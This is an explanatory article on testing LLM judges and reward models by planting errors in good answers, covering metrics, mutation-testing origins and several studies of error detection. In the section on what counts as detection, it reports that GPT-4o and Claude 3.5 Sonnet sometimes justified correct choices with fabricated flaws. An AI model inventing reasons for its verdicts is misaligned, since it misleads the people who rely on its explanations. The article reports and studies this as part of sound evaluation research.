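# Inserting errors into language model answers to test whether evaluators notice them

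## What the test measures and why errors are inserted on purpose

Researchers insert errors on purpose to test an evaluator, meaning whatever grades the answers of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher copies a good answer and adds one or more known errors, such as a wrong year, a reversed contrast or a comparison that now favours the wrong side, while keeping the prose fluent. The researcher then gives the corrupted copy to the evaluator and checks whether the grade drops.

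Developers use evaluators' grades to rank models on leaderboards, filter training data and train new models. If an evaluator overlooks wrong dates, training on its scores does not reward a model for getting dates right.

### Evaluators and grading formats

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers, usually after writing feedback on them. It needs no human annotation, and changing the criteria takes only a new prompt. Researchers who want to know why an answer got its grade can read the feedback.

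A reward model outputs a single number for each answer, with no explanation. Developers build one by attaching a scoring layer to a language model and training it on preferences (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*). They then use its score in place of human approval when training other models.

Human raters supply many of those preferences, and researchers usually check LLM judges against human ratings. The instructions given to raters vary. For example, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to give each answer an overall mark from 1 to 5 and a separate group to say whether it contained particular kinds of error.

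In pointwise grading, the evaluator scores one answer alone, for instance from 1 to 10, and can check the facts only against its own knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt for a single score covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. One wrong date may be too small an error to change that score.

In pairwise grading, the evaluator picks the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie. LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so careful experimenters present every pair in both orders. They can also derive a preference from two pointwise scores by choosing the answer with the higher score, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does. Reward models are used in pairwise tests this way.

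In reference-guided grading, the judge receives a correct answer to compare with the one it is grading. Many later studies took their formats from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), whose prompt instructs the judge to begin by comparing the two texts and to correct any mistakes. When the reference is the original answer, the judge only has to spot a difference. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) notes that many open-ended questions have no single correct answer to supply.

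### Why agreement with human preferences is not enough

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its choices with people's. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the best-known result, from 2023, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Agreement depends heavily on the task. In *DSArena* (2026), a collection of human votes on the work of data-analysis agents, three recent judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) matched the voters in 66 to 67% of 500 comparisons.

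Neither figure measures how often a judge catches an error. Two ordinary answers differ in length, layout, tone and content, so we can't tell from a preference which difference decided it. If people prefer the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs, a program that only counts words and picks the longer answer would agree with them 80% of the time.

Some language model judges do take such shortcuts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with text in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. Four of five judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did, though these figures are rough because the comparison used only 30 pairs. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that the models it examined had different preferences, including on length, and warns that a single agreement score can hide such differences.

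Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall mark the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive. The answers came from 2023 models such as Falcon 40B, but the problem lies with the readers as much as with the models. A judge could match these raters perfectly and still miss false statements.

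Son and colleagues tested two reward models on 818 ordinary pairs of Korean answers, and the models picked the answer that people had rated higher 89% and 90% of the time. On 54 pairs made of an original answer and its corrupted copy, the same models picked the original 43% and 39% of the time. With so few pairs, those last two figures can't be distinguished from guessing, but they are far below the models' accuracy on ordinary pairs.

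An original and its corrupted copy answer the same question with nearly the same wording and length and the same layout. If the evaluator consistently grades them differently, the error is the most likely cause. Editing can introduce other differences, so good studies also include harmless edits, which change the wording but should not affect the grade. The researcher also knows which answer is worse without asking anyone. Mohammadi (2026) points out in *trajectory-judge* that a study relying on human labels tests the labeller as well as the judge.

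A drawback of inserting errors on purpose is that it makes the test somewhat artificial. Son and colleagues point out that, in practice, an evaluator rarely sees two answers that are identical except for one false detail.

### Detection, false alarms and paired discrimination

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of corrupted answers in which the evaluator flags or penalises the error. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the evaluator flags as wrong.

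Pointwise scores don't directly show whether a judge noticed an error, so Doddapaneni and colleagues measured how often the corrupted answer received the same score as the original. A lower percentage is better, but a judge whose scores vary from run to run will also get a low percentage, even if it misses the errors. The result therefore means little unless the same judge has also graded answers with harmless edits.

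For pairs, the natural measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the original. Guessing gives 50%, and so does always choosing the first answer if the experimenter averages over both orders. This baseline holds only when the evaluator must choose one answer. If the study allows ties and counts them as misses, an evaluator that calls most pairs equal can score well below 50%.

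A detection rate can be very misleading on its own. Mohammadi inserted faults into the recorded runs of a simulated customer-support agent and asked two language models which runs were faulty. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 of the correct ones.

Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting the rate of flags on the originals from the rate of flags on their corrupted copies. In the notation that Ghafouri (2026) uses in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a study of agents that work with health records, the formula is

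paired discrimination = (b10 − b01) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b10 counts the pairs in which the evaluator flags only the corrupted answer, and b01 counts those in which it flags only the original. Pairs with two flags or none drop out, since they show no sign that the error made a difference. The result runs from −1 to 1.

Take 100 pairs with these verdicts:

| | Flag on the original | No flag on the original | Total |
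|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on the corrupted answer | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| No flag on the corrupted answer | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 45%. Paired discrimination is (25 − 10) / 100 = 0.15. This equals 0.60 − 0.45 because the 35 pairs with two flags count equally in both rates and cancel.

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether a difference in paired yes-or-no data, such as this 0.15, could be luck. It uses only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ. Here there are 35, split 25 to 10, and 35 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 1.7% of the time. A split of 15 to 0 would also give 0.15 but would be far stronger evidence, so a study should report the two counts as well as their difference.

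Llama's paired discrimination in Mohammadi's experiment was −0.01. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, is a clearer example. Mohammadi showed it only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and included four types of fault that did not change the reply. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, although it saw the same text with and without them. Its paired discrimination on them was zero.

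Studies use "detection" for several different events, so even a sound count of detections leaves unclear what the evaluator did. The evaluator may name the error in its feedback, lower the score, or prefer the original answer when shown both versions. It may also prefer the original but justify the choice by citing a flaw that does not exist.

A judge's score or choice does not always show whether it noticed the error. Doddapaneni and colleagues looked at cases in which a judge had given the corrupted answer the same score as the original, and found that the written explanation sometimes identified the error anyway. Such cases would count as successes in a study based on written feedback but as misses in one based on scores. When judges compare two answers, they can also choose the original without identifying the error. In the experiment by Son and colleagues, GPT-4o preferred the original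 in 36 of the 54 pairs but identified the real error in only 26, so it made at least ten of its correct choices for some other reason. The researchers found fabricated reasons in 13 of GPT-4o's verdicts and 16 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Human raters also misjudge answers. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question, and raters marked them as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the raters' other judgments.

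Identifying the inserted error is the strongest evidence that an evaluator noticed it. Reward models cannot do this because they produce no text, so comparisons between reward models and LLM judges have to use scores and preferences.

### Origins of the method

Programmers have planted errors to check their tests since the 1970s. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed mutation testing in a 1978 paper that Cummings (2019) summarises in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as swapping an operator, and runs the program's tests on the changed version, called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if a test gives a different result on it than on the original, and the share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are. Testers leave mutants that behave exactly like the original program out of the count, much as an experimenter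 must discard an edit that turns out not to be an error.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) examines two assumptions that support the method. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that a skilled programmer's work is correct or close to correct, so small changes resemble real bugs. The coupling effect means that tests that expose very small changes tend to expose larger ones too. Neither assumption automatically holds for language. For example, a judge that catches a changed year may still miss a bad argument. Budd and colleagues also require the original program to pass every test, which rules out false alarms from the start. An LLM judge may still flag errors in a correct answer, so tests of evaluators need a paired measure of false alarms.

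*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this thinking to language systems with CheckList, a method for testing one behaviour at a time. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers. Invariance tests make a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. Directional expectation tests make a change that should push the result in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment classifier changed its prediction in 20.8% of the location swaps, and its sentiment score rose in 34.6% of the cases where a negative phrase was added. When the system being tested is an evaluator, harmless edits to an answer are invariance tests and corrupted answers are directional expectation tests. Doddapaneni and colleagues cite CheckList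 as a precedent for their own checklist.

Injected errors had meanwhile reached the evaluation of summaries, and Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, place their own test of LLM judges in that line. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, put up to three errors into human-written summaries by swapping names and pronouns, negating verbs and replacing adjectives with their opposites. They then checked ten automatic metrics, formulas and small models that score a summary against its source. A usable metric, they proposed, has to meet five conditions:

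- its scores lie between those of an unrelated summary and a correct one;
- they fall as errors accumulate;
- they do so for every type of error;
- they do so in every kind of text;
- they track human judgement.

ROUGE-1, a widely used metric that counts shared words, failed on one-sentence news summaries. Its average score rose from 10.61 for the intact summaries to 10.92 as errors other than swapped names and pronouns accumulated.

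Gabriel and colleagues also ran the metrics on model-written summaries, with whatever mistakes the model had made. Metrics that performed poorly on injected errors also performed poorly on these summaries, but good performance carried over less reliably. FEQA, for example, generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the source. Its score fell steadily with each injected error, yet its correlation with the level of error in model-written one-sentence news summaries was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

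## How a corrupted answer is built and checked

An experimenter builds a corrupted answer by choosing a good original, deciding what error to insert and how large to make it, making the edit, and fixing anything elsewhere in the text that would reveal the error. Other people then confirm that the new statement is false. The experimenter also makes harmless edits as controls. A mistake at any of these steps can make the evaluator seem worse or better than it is.

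### Choosing the originals

The original answer should be correct and contain facts that someone can check. Son and colleagues began with 106 Korean answers that people had scored above four out of five. They dropped 18 because the task, such as making up a story, was unsuitable for inserting factual errors. Requests for opinions or ideas pose a similar problem, since an edit may change the answer without making it wrong.

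Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the original answers and checked a random quarter of them by hand. They found these largely correct, and argued that an occasional mistake would not matter because they only needed to know whether the score fell after an error was inserted. Such mistakes do matter when measuring false alarms, because if the judge flags a wrong date that was already in the original, the experimenter will count that correct flag as a false alarm. A judge that has already marked the original down also has less room to lower the score for the inserted error.

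### One passage with errors of three sizes

Son and colleagues made errors at the level of the word, the sentence and the paragraph. The following answer to the question "How do the Suez and Panama canals differ?" shows how the levels work:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and the Panama Canal in 1914. Of the two, only the Panama Canal has locks. The Suez Canal is 193 km long, more than twice the length of the 82 km Panama Canal.

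| Edit | New text | What stays the same | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word level | The Suez Canal opened in 1896 and the Panama Canal in 1914. | The other sentences, and the order in which the canals opened | Knowing when the Suez Canal opened |
| Sentence level | The Suez Canal has locks, whereas the Panama Canal does not. | The dates, the lengths and the form of the contrast | Knowing whether either canal has locks |
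| Paragraph level | The Panama Canal opened in 1869 and the Suez Canal in 1914. The Panama Canal has no locks, whereas the Suez Canal does. At 193 km, the Panama Canal is also more than twice as long as the Suez Canal, which is 82 km long. | The numbers, the sentence structure and the overall argument | Knowing any one of the facts |
| Harmless | The Panama Canal has locks, whereas the Suez Canal does not. | All the facts | Nothing, since the sentence is still true |

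None of the three corrupted versions contradicts itself, so careful reading isn't enough to catch the error. The evaluator also needs some knowledge of the canals or a correct answer for comparison. To test reading alone, the experimenter could keep both lengths but write that the Suez Canal, at 193 km, is shorter than the Panama Canal, at 82 km. An evaluator can catch that error by comparing the two numbers.

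The word-level error is hard to notice because 1896 is still in the nineteenth century and still earlier than 1914, when the Panama Canal opened. Changing the date to 1969 would have made the Suez Canal the newer of the two, which would have surprised many more readers.

The paragraph-level edit makes two dates, two lengths and two statements about locks false. Someone who knows only that the Panama Canal has locks would catch both this edit and the sentence-level error, but would miss the wrong date. A higher detection rate on larger edits may therefore mean only that the evaluator had more chances to find an error, not that it follows arguments better than it checks dates.

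The swap also works only because the passage doesn't say where the canals are. If the original had mentioned Egypt, the corrupted version would have put the Panama Canal there.

The harmless edit closely resembles the sentence-level error, but with the canal names swapped. A judge that penalises both edits is reacting to the change in wording, while one that penalises only the false edit can probably identify which canal has locks.

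### Repairing inconsistencies

Suppose the original answer also said that the Panama Canal opened 45 years after the Suez Canal. Changing the Suez date from 1869 to 1896 reduces the gap to 18 years, so a judge could find the error by subtraction. The experimenter has to change 45 to 18 or accept that the item tests arithmetic as well as knowledge. Each further change of this kind adds another false statement, so it is easier to pick a fact that appears only once and that no other statement depends on.

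Editors can miss inconsistencies that an inserted error creates. Gharsallah and colleagues built a pipeline that turns each answer into a series of increasingly wrong versions, and they illustrate it with a passage about Independence Day in the United States. The first corrupted version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. But it still calls the holiday the "Fourth of July" and says Congress voted for independence two days before the adoption, on July 2. A judge could reject this version because its dates conflict, without knowing any history.

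### Rules and language models as editors

The simplest way to corrupt an answer is with a short program. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) applies five rules to answers in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili: change the numbers, delete names, cut off the last sentences, shuffle the sentences, or pad the answer with repeated sentences. Such a program costs almost nothing to run and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

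However, a rule can't distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. A program that alters numbers could turn 1869 into 1896, but it could also turn "about 80 km" into "about 82 km". Rules can also depend on features that some languages lack. KC's program finds names partly by their capital letters, and it is unclear how well this works in Hindi and Arabic, whose scripts have none.

KC acknowledges that the rules do not cover subtle factual errors or fluent false statements, which limits what the results can show about factual checking. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, chose the undamaged answer in 82% of its English comparisons, excluding ties. That average covers all five kinds of damage, including repetition, which a judge can notice without knowing the subject.

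A language model can make changes that are difficult to write as rules, such as reversing an argument. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) prompts a model to write a subtly incorrect version that contains two or three factual errors but stays fluent, confident and plausible. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test of language models' knowledge, uses a more detailed prompt, which instructs the model to identify the core concepts of a correct statement and then pick a strategy, such as reversing cause and effect, changing the order of events or widening the scope of a claim. The model also has to match the style and terminology of the original.

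Models do not always follow these instructions. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo insert the errors and explain each one. Sometimes it strayed from the error they had asked for or made it in the wrong style. Other times it explained the right error but left it out of the answer. If nobody checked for this, evaluators would be wrongly marked as missing errors that were never inserted.

The choice of model also matters. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had three language models damage correct texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They ranked automatic metrics by how closely their scores followed the level of damage, and again by how closely they followed human judgements. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. On questions in Czech and Slovak, the correlation was above 0.9 in several set-ups. On news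 summaries, it reached 0.83 with Qwen 3 30B as the editor but was only 0.04 in one set-up with Llama 3.3 70B.

Eigler and colleagues also warn about using the same model as both editor and judge, and they used different models for the two roles. One danger is that the editor and judge would share the same factual errors. If a model has learned the wrong year for a canal's opening, it may miss that error when judging an answer, and when editing one it may fail to identify which changes make a statement false.

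### BUMP and the case for human editors

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) contains 889 pairs, each with a news summary and a copy into which a person has edited a single error. It was built to test metrics of faithfulness, meaning how well a summary sticks to the facts in its article.

Many earlier test sets used model-written summaries in which people had labelled the errors. These summaries vary in length and content, and each may contain several errors. They also can't show whether a metric works on errors written by people. Ma and colleagues wanted pairs of summaries that differed only by one small human edit, so that they could check whether the metric's score fell after the edit and compare results across types of error.

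Crowdworkers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk inserted the errors. For 693 of the pairs, workers were told which of seven types of error to insert. Six of the types were a wrong action, a wrong person or thing, and a wrong time or place, each in an intrinsic form that used information from the article and an extrinsic form that used something new. The seventh was a pronoun or other reference that pointed to the wrong thing or to nothing. For the other 196 pairs, a separate group of workers could insert any error they liked.

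Human editors' work also needed checking. Nine workers qualified for the first task by correctly identifying at least six of seven sample errors, but 16% of their edits were still of the wrong type. In one case, a worker who was asked to insert a wrong time or place instead raised the value of a drugs seizure from $105 million to $250 million. Ma and colleagues relabelled such edits and kept them. In a pilot of the free task, some workers had only added or removed material, so the final instructions required the two versions to cover a similar amount of information. The edited summary also had to be grammatical and plausible.

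BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, gave the corrupted summary a lower score than the correct one in 92% of the 693 pairs. But when Ma and colleagues pooled all these summaries, a randomly chosen correct one outscored a randomly chosen corrupted one only about 60% of the time. Scores varied much more between summaries than they changed because of one error. A metric can therefore do very well on pairs and still be poor at deciding whether a single summary contains an error.

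Ma and colleagues also found that the metrics separated correct from incorrect summaries less well in BUMP than in an earlier set of model-written summaries from the same news source. They conclude that human-written errors are harder to detect than model errors. The comparison can't establish this on its own, because a model-written summary may contain several errors and differ from a correct one in other ways.

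### Plausible errors, and how many to insert

An absurd error makes the test too easy. One BUMP article describes a couple who love the 1960s and enjoy an old record player. One worker replaced the wife's name in the summary with an unrelated name, Tim Horton, and 11 of the 12 metrics scored the edited summary lower. Another worker changed the record player to a black-and-white television, which suits the decade, and only four metrics scored that version lower. Ma and colleagues picked this example to show how difficult freely chosen errors can be. BARTScore, however, did slightly better overall on freely chosen errors than on the others.

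Some substitutions are easy to spot because they don't fit the sentence. Doddapaneni and colleagues give the example of replacing Poland with London. If the sentence is about a country, a judge that doesn't know the correct answer can still notice that London is a city. Replacing Poland with Hungary would be a better test of factual knowledge. But some errors are so subtle that experts disagree about whether they are errors, and missing one is weak evidence that an evaluator is poor.

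Most errors that matter in practice occur alongside others, which is a reason to insert several into an answer. But the detection rate for whole answers rises with the number of errors, even if the judge is no better at spotting any particular one. If a judge has a 30% chance of catching each error, and the chances are independent, it will catch at least one of three errors 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Inserting several errors also makes it unclear which one lowered the score. The experimenter can find out only from written feedback, which reward models do not produce.

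### Changes in tone, length and spelling

When a language model rewrites an answer to change one fact, it may also change the tone, length or grammar. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in tests of reward models. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when the researchers had told it to change nothing else. If it inserted a wrong date into a badly typed answer and also fixed the spelling, the reward might go up even if the reward model had penalised the date. The experimenter would then mistakenly record a miss.

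Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the text twice. The first rewrite removes the feature that interests them, and the second puts it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out, since both rewrites should contain the same side effects. For a text that starts out with the feature, the two ways of estimating its effect are

single rewrite: R(original) − R(first rewrite)

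double rewrite: R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite)

where R is the score from the reward model.

To test the method, the researchers chose a feature that should not affect a film review's score: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. The reward model gave one of these reviews, which began with "It", a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening "It", and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

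The proof that the method gives the right answer on average assumes that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction, and that they add to the reward in the same way whether or not the feature is present.

An experimenter could use the same approach for factual errors by having a model change 1869 to 1896, having it change the date back, and comparing the two rewrites. Reber and colleagues tested features such as sentiment, length and helpfulness, so it is uncertain how well this would work for facts. A model asked to write something false might also make it sound more confident, and might keep that tone when it corrects the error, which would break the first assumption.

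To insert a wrong date, the model can propose the replacement and a program can paste it into the original, leaving every other character unchanged. This is easier than double rewriting, which is more useful for paragraph-level errors, where the model has to rewrite much of the text.

### Confirming the errors and adding controls

Someone other than the editor should confirm that each error is really an error. Son and colleagues kept only errors that all three reviewers judged false. Doddapaneni and colleagues had students with a background in language models compare every edited answer with its original and label the edit valid, invalid or harmless. An edit was valid only if it should lower the grade.

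These checks establish that a statement is wrong, but not that an ordinary reader would notice. A reviewer who sees both versions, or knows which words have changed, has a much easier task than an evaluator grading one answer. Discarding errors that reviewers can't confirm also tends to remove the most obscure ones, so the remaining errors may be easier to notice than the full set the editors produced.

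Doddapaneni and colleagues collected 516 harmless edits. Some were failed attempts at corruption, in which GPT-4 Turbo had changed the answer without making it worse. The others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked that a sample of these kept all the facts.

The failed corruptions are probably the better controls. The same model produced them under similar instructions, so they should have similar side effects. A paraphrase can change every sentence, and a judge may react to it more strongly than to a single new word. The best control for changing 1869 to 1896 is an equally small edit, such as replacing "whereas" with "while".

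### How truncated answers passed four checks

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment that went wrong because nobody had read the generated text. A language model received short extracts from Turkish Wikipedia and wrote a correct answer and a wrong one about each, composing the wrong answer separately instead of editing the correct one. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2) then had to choose the answer more faithful to the extract.

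Ballı defines "selection accuracy" as how often a judge makes the same choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2, and reports the share of correct choices separately as "factual accuracy". On 500 Turkish pairs written by DeepSeek, GLM's selection accuracy was about 64%, compared with 96% on an English benchmark.

Four checks seemed to support the result:

1. The sample was large. With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval ran from 60% to 68%.
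2. The result replicated. An earlier run with 50 pairs had shown the same pattern, with a score of 54%.
3. There was a plausible explanation. Ballı ruled out the way GLM splits Turkish words into pieces, and found signs in the developers' technical reports that GLM had seen relatively little text in languages other than Chinese and English. DeepSeek's wrong answers were also only about two words long, and Ballı reasoned that such short texts would be hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish.
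4. A controlled experiment pointed to the writer of the answers. GLM scored 61% on 200 pairs written by DeepSeek and 100% on pairs written by Gemini.

Ballı then read the Turkish answers and found that none of DeepSeek's intended wrong answers was usable. Of these, 81.0% started with a conversational phrase such as "Tabii ki" ("of course") and broke off almost immediately. Another 12.2% were exact copies of the correct answer, so the judges were comparing two identical answers. The remaining 6.8% were other fragments.

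The cause was a setting in Ballı's program that limited the judges' replies to five tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for "A" or "B", but also applied when DeepSeek wrote the answers. Gemini's answers came through a different part of the program that did not impose the limit. Ballı raised the limit for writing to 300 tokens, told the model not to use introductory phrases and ran the experiment again.

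| DeepSeek's Turkish pairs | With the fault | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Usable wrong answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of a wrong answer | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM's selection accuracy | 61% (200 pairs) | 100% (80 pairs) |
| GLM's factual accuracy | 84.5% | 99% |
| DeepSeek's factual accuracy on its own pairs | 88% | 100% |

GLM's weakness in Turkish had disappeared. The short answers had also distorted a real preference. Ballı had asked the judges to choose between two copies of the same correct answer, one with a bullet point in front. DeepSeek chose the bulleted copy 43% of the time when the Turkish answer was one or two words long, but 81% of the time when it had at least 16 words. From the short answers alone, Ballı would have concluded that DeepSeek slightly preferred plain text.

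In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a program's output is correct. Ballı argues that rule-based edits have a simple oracle, because a program can compare each corrupted text with its original. To demonstrate this, Ballı wrote a rule to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, and made it randomly skip some. Comparing the texts identified all 20 skipped sentences. Ballı argues that wrong answers written freely by a language model have no such oracle, so someone has to read them.

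The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Comparing texts shows that something has changed, not that the new statement is false, so the harmless canal edit would pass. Simple automatic checks would also have exposed much of Ballı's fault, since a comparison would have found the exact copies and an average length of two words was a clear warning. Ballı noticed the short answers during the third check but took them as part of the reason for GLM's poor result.

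Ballı's proposed protocol combines reading with simple counts, to be done before calculating any results. For each combination of model, language and prompt, the researcher should:

- read 15 to 20 generated items in full;
- report their average length;
- report how many are copies of the correct answer, and how many are fragments or start with a conversational phrase;
- repair or exclude the whole group if the share of faulty items is above single digits.

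If a fraction p of the items is faulty, a random sample of n items has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one faulty item. For a 99% chance, the researcher has to read 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are.

Ballı derived these thresholds from one faulty experiment and does not present them as universal. They work best for faults that affect many items. If 5% of the items are faulty, a researcher who reads 20 has a 36% chance of seeing no faulty ones. Checking every item, as Ma and colleagues and Doddapaneni and colleagues did, takes much longer but can catch occasional failures, including fluent answers that lack the intended error.

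## The experiment with word, sentence and paragraph errors in Korean answers

In 2024, Son and colleagues inserted a word, sentence or paragraph error into each of 54 good Korean answers. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest language models at the time, to grade the answers. Each model pointed out the inserted error in nine of the 54 answers. Of the 34 single-word errors, GPT-4o pointed out one and Claude none.

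The experiment was small and the errors differed in more than size, so these figures don't fully support the general conclusion that judges notice large errors and overlook small ones.

### From 106 answers to 54

The answers came from KUDGE, a dataset that Son and colleagues built to test evaluators in Korean. They wrote 90 instructions on Korean subjects such as history, food and politics. Each instruction called for a particular kind of reasoning, such as comparing two things or explaining causes. Thirty-one language models responded to the instructions, and two people scored each answer from 1 to 5 using a reference answer and a scoring rubric. Their scores matched 52% of the time and differed by one point another 31%. The researchers averaged the two scores and excluded answers on which they differed by more than one point.

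The corruption experiment used a sample of 106 answers with an average score of 4.5 or 5. The raters agreed least often about high scores, so a high average is only moderate evidence that an answer contained no mistakes.

The researchers removed 18 unsuitable items, and one annotator inserted false information into the other 88 answers, highlighting and explaining each change. Three reviewers then judged each altered segment true or false. The researchers discarded 34 answers because the reviewers could not identify the error, which left 54 that all three had judged false.

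The discarded answers make up 39% of the 88. Some of those edits may not have been errors, and others may have involved facts that the reviewers didn't know. Son and colleagues describe the inaccuracies they wanted to test as ones that native Korean speakers easily spot. That may be true of the 54 they kept, but the review doesn't establish it, because the reviewers judged segments already picked out for them.

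The reviewers' 100% on the 54 answers also results from the selection, because the researchers discarded every answer on which the reviewers failed. It is therefore not fairly comparable with the judges' 17%. A fair comparison would have new raters score the corrupted answers, without highlighting, under the original conditions, in which people spent about two and a half minutes on each answer.

### One example at each level

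The printed example of a word-level error comes from an answer about the effects of Japanese colonial rule on the Korean language. The annotator changed the start of the colonial period from 1910 to 1110 and left the end at 1945. This makes the period 835 years long, so a reader could reject it without remembering the correct year. The error also looks like a typo, so a judge that noticed it might not mention it, especially since the rest of the answer doesn't depend on the date.

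At the sentence level, the annotator reversed a contrast between two poets. In the original answer, Yun Dong-ju expressed the pain of the colonial era through despair, gloom and resistance, while Baek Seok wrote about the beauty of everyday life. The corrupted version attributes hope, happiness and acceptance to Yun, and emptiness and the loss of everyday beauty to Baek. Noticing the error takes some knowledge of Korean poetry. Whether it counts as an error is also partly a matter of interpretation, since a critic could find some hope in Yun's poems.

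The paragraph-level example compares Korean and French gardens. The original explains that traditional Korean gardens avoid symmetry in order to reflect nature, whereas French Baroque gardens seek balance and perfect proportions. The annotator swapped the countries throughout, so the answer now describes irregular French gardens and symmetrical "Korean Baroque" ones. (The caption calls this a word-level corruption, evidently by mistake, since the note above it describes a reversal running through the entire passage.)

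The annotator left the end of the garden passage unchanged, where the difference is attributed to the East valuing naturalness and the West valuing balance. After the swap, the French gardens fit Eastern taste and the Korean gardens fit Western taste. A judge could notice this contradiction without knowing anything about gardens, and the phrase "Korean Baroque" is another clue. If other paragraph-level edits left similar traces, the judges may have caught them by reading carefully, without checking any facts.

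### Errors named in the written feedback

The judges first graded each corrupted answer on its own. Son and colleagues did not use the scores to measure detection, because it was unclear how many points a judge should deduct for each error. Instead, they read the judges' feedback and counted the answers for which a judge identified the inserted error.

| Level | Errors | Named by GPT-4o | 95% interval | Named by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% interval |
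|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 (3%) | 1–15% | 0 (0%) | 0–10% |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 (31%) | 13–58% | 3 (23%) | 8–50% |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 (57%) | 25–84% | 6 (86%) | 49–97% |
| All | 54 | 9 (17%) | 9–29% | 9 (17%) | 9–29% |

The paper reports 21.4% for Claude's sentence-level result, but 3 of 13 is 23.1%. The reported figure matches 3 of 14, which would bring the total to 55 answers, so it may come from an earlier count.

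Son and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the table uses Wilson score intervals, which suit small samples better than the usual textbook formula. That formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which an average over many items follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals calculated this way can be badly wrong on small tests, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For Claude's 6 of 7, the textbook formula gives a range from 60% to 112%. For its 0 of 34, the range has zero width, which would wrongly imply certainty that Claude never catches a word-level error.

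With a detection rate of p on n items, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 6 of 7, p is 0.857 and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.97. So when Son and colleagues write that Claude identified nearly all the paragraph-level errors, that is true of these seven answers. On a larger set of similar errors, the rate could be close to a half.

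The evidence for a difference between word-level errors and larger ones is much stronger. GPT-4o named 1 of the 34 word-level errors and 8 of the 20 larger ones. If the two groups were equally easy to detect, the probability of a split this uneven would be less than 0.1% by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Claude named none of the word-level errors and 9 of the larger ones, a split with an even lower probability.

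The difference between sentences and paragraphs is less certain. It would arise by luck about 2% of the time for Claude and 36% of the time for GPT-4o. The paragraph-level results also don't show that Claude was the better judge. It named two more of the seven errors than GPT-4o did. Even if Claude caught everything GPT-4o caught plus two more, a gap that one-sided would arise by luck half the time between equally good judges.

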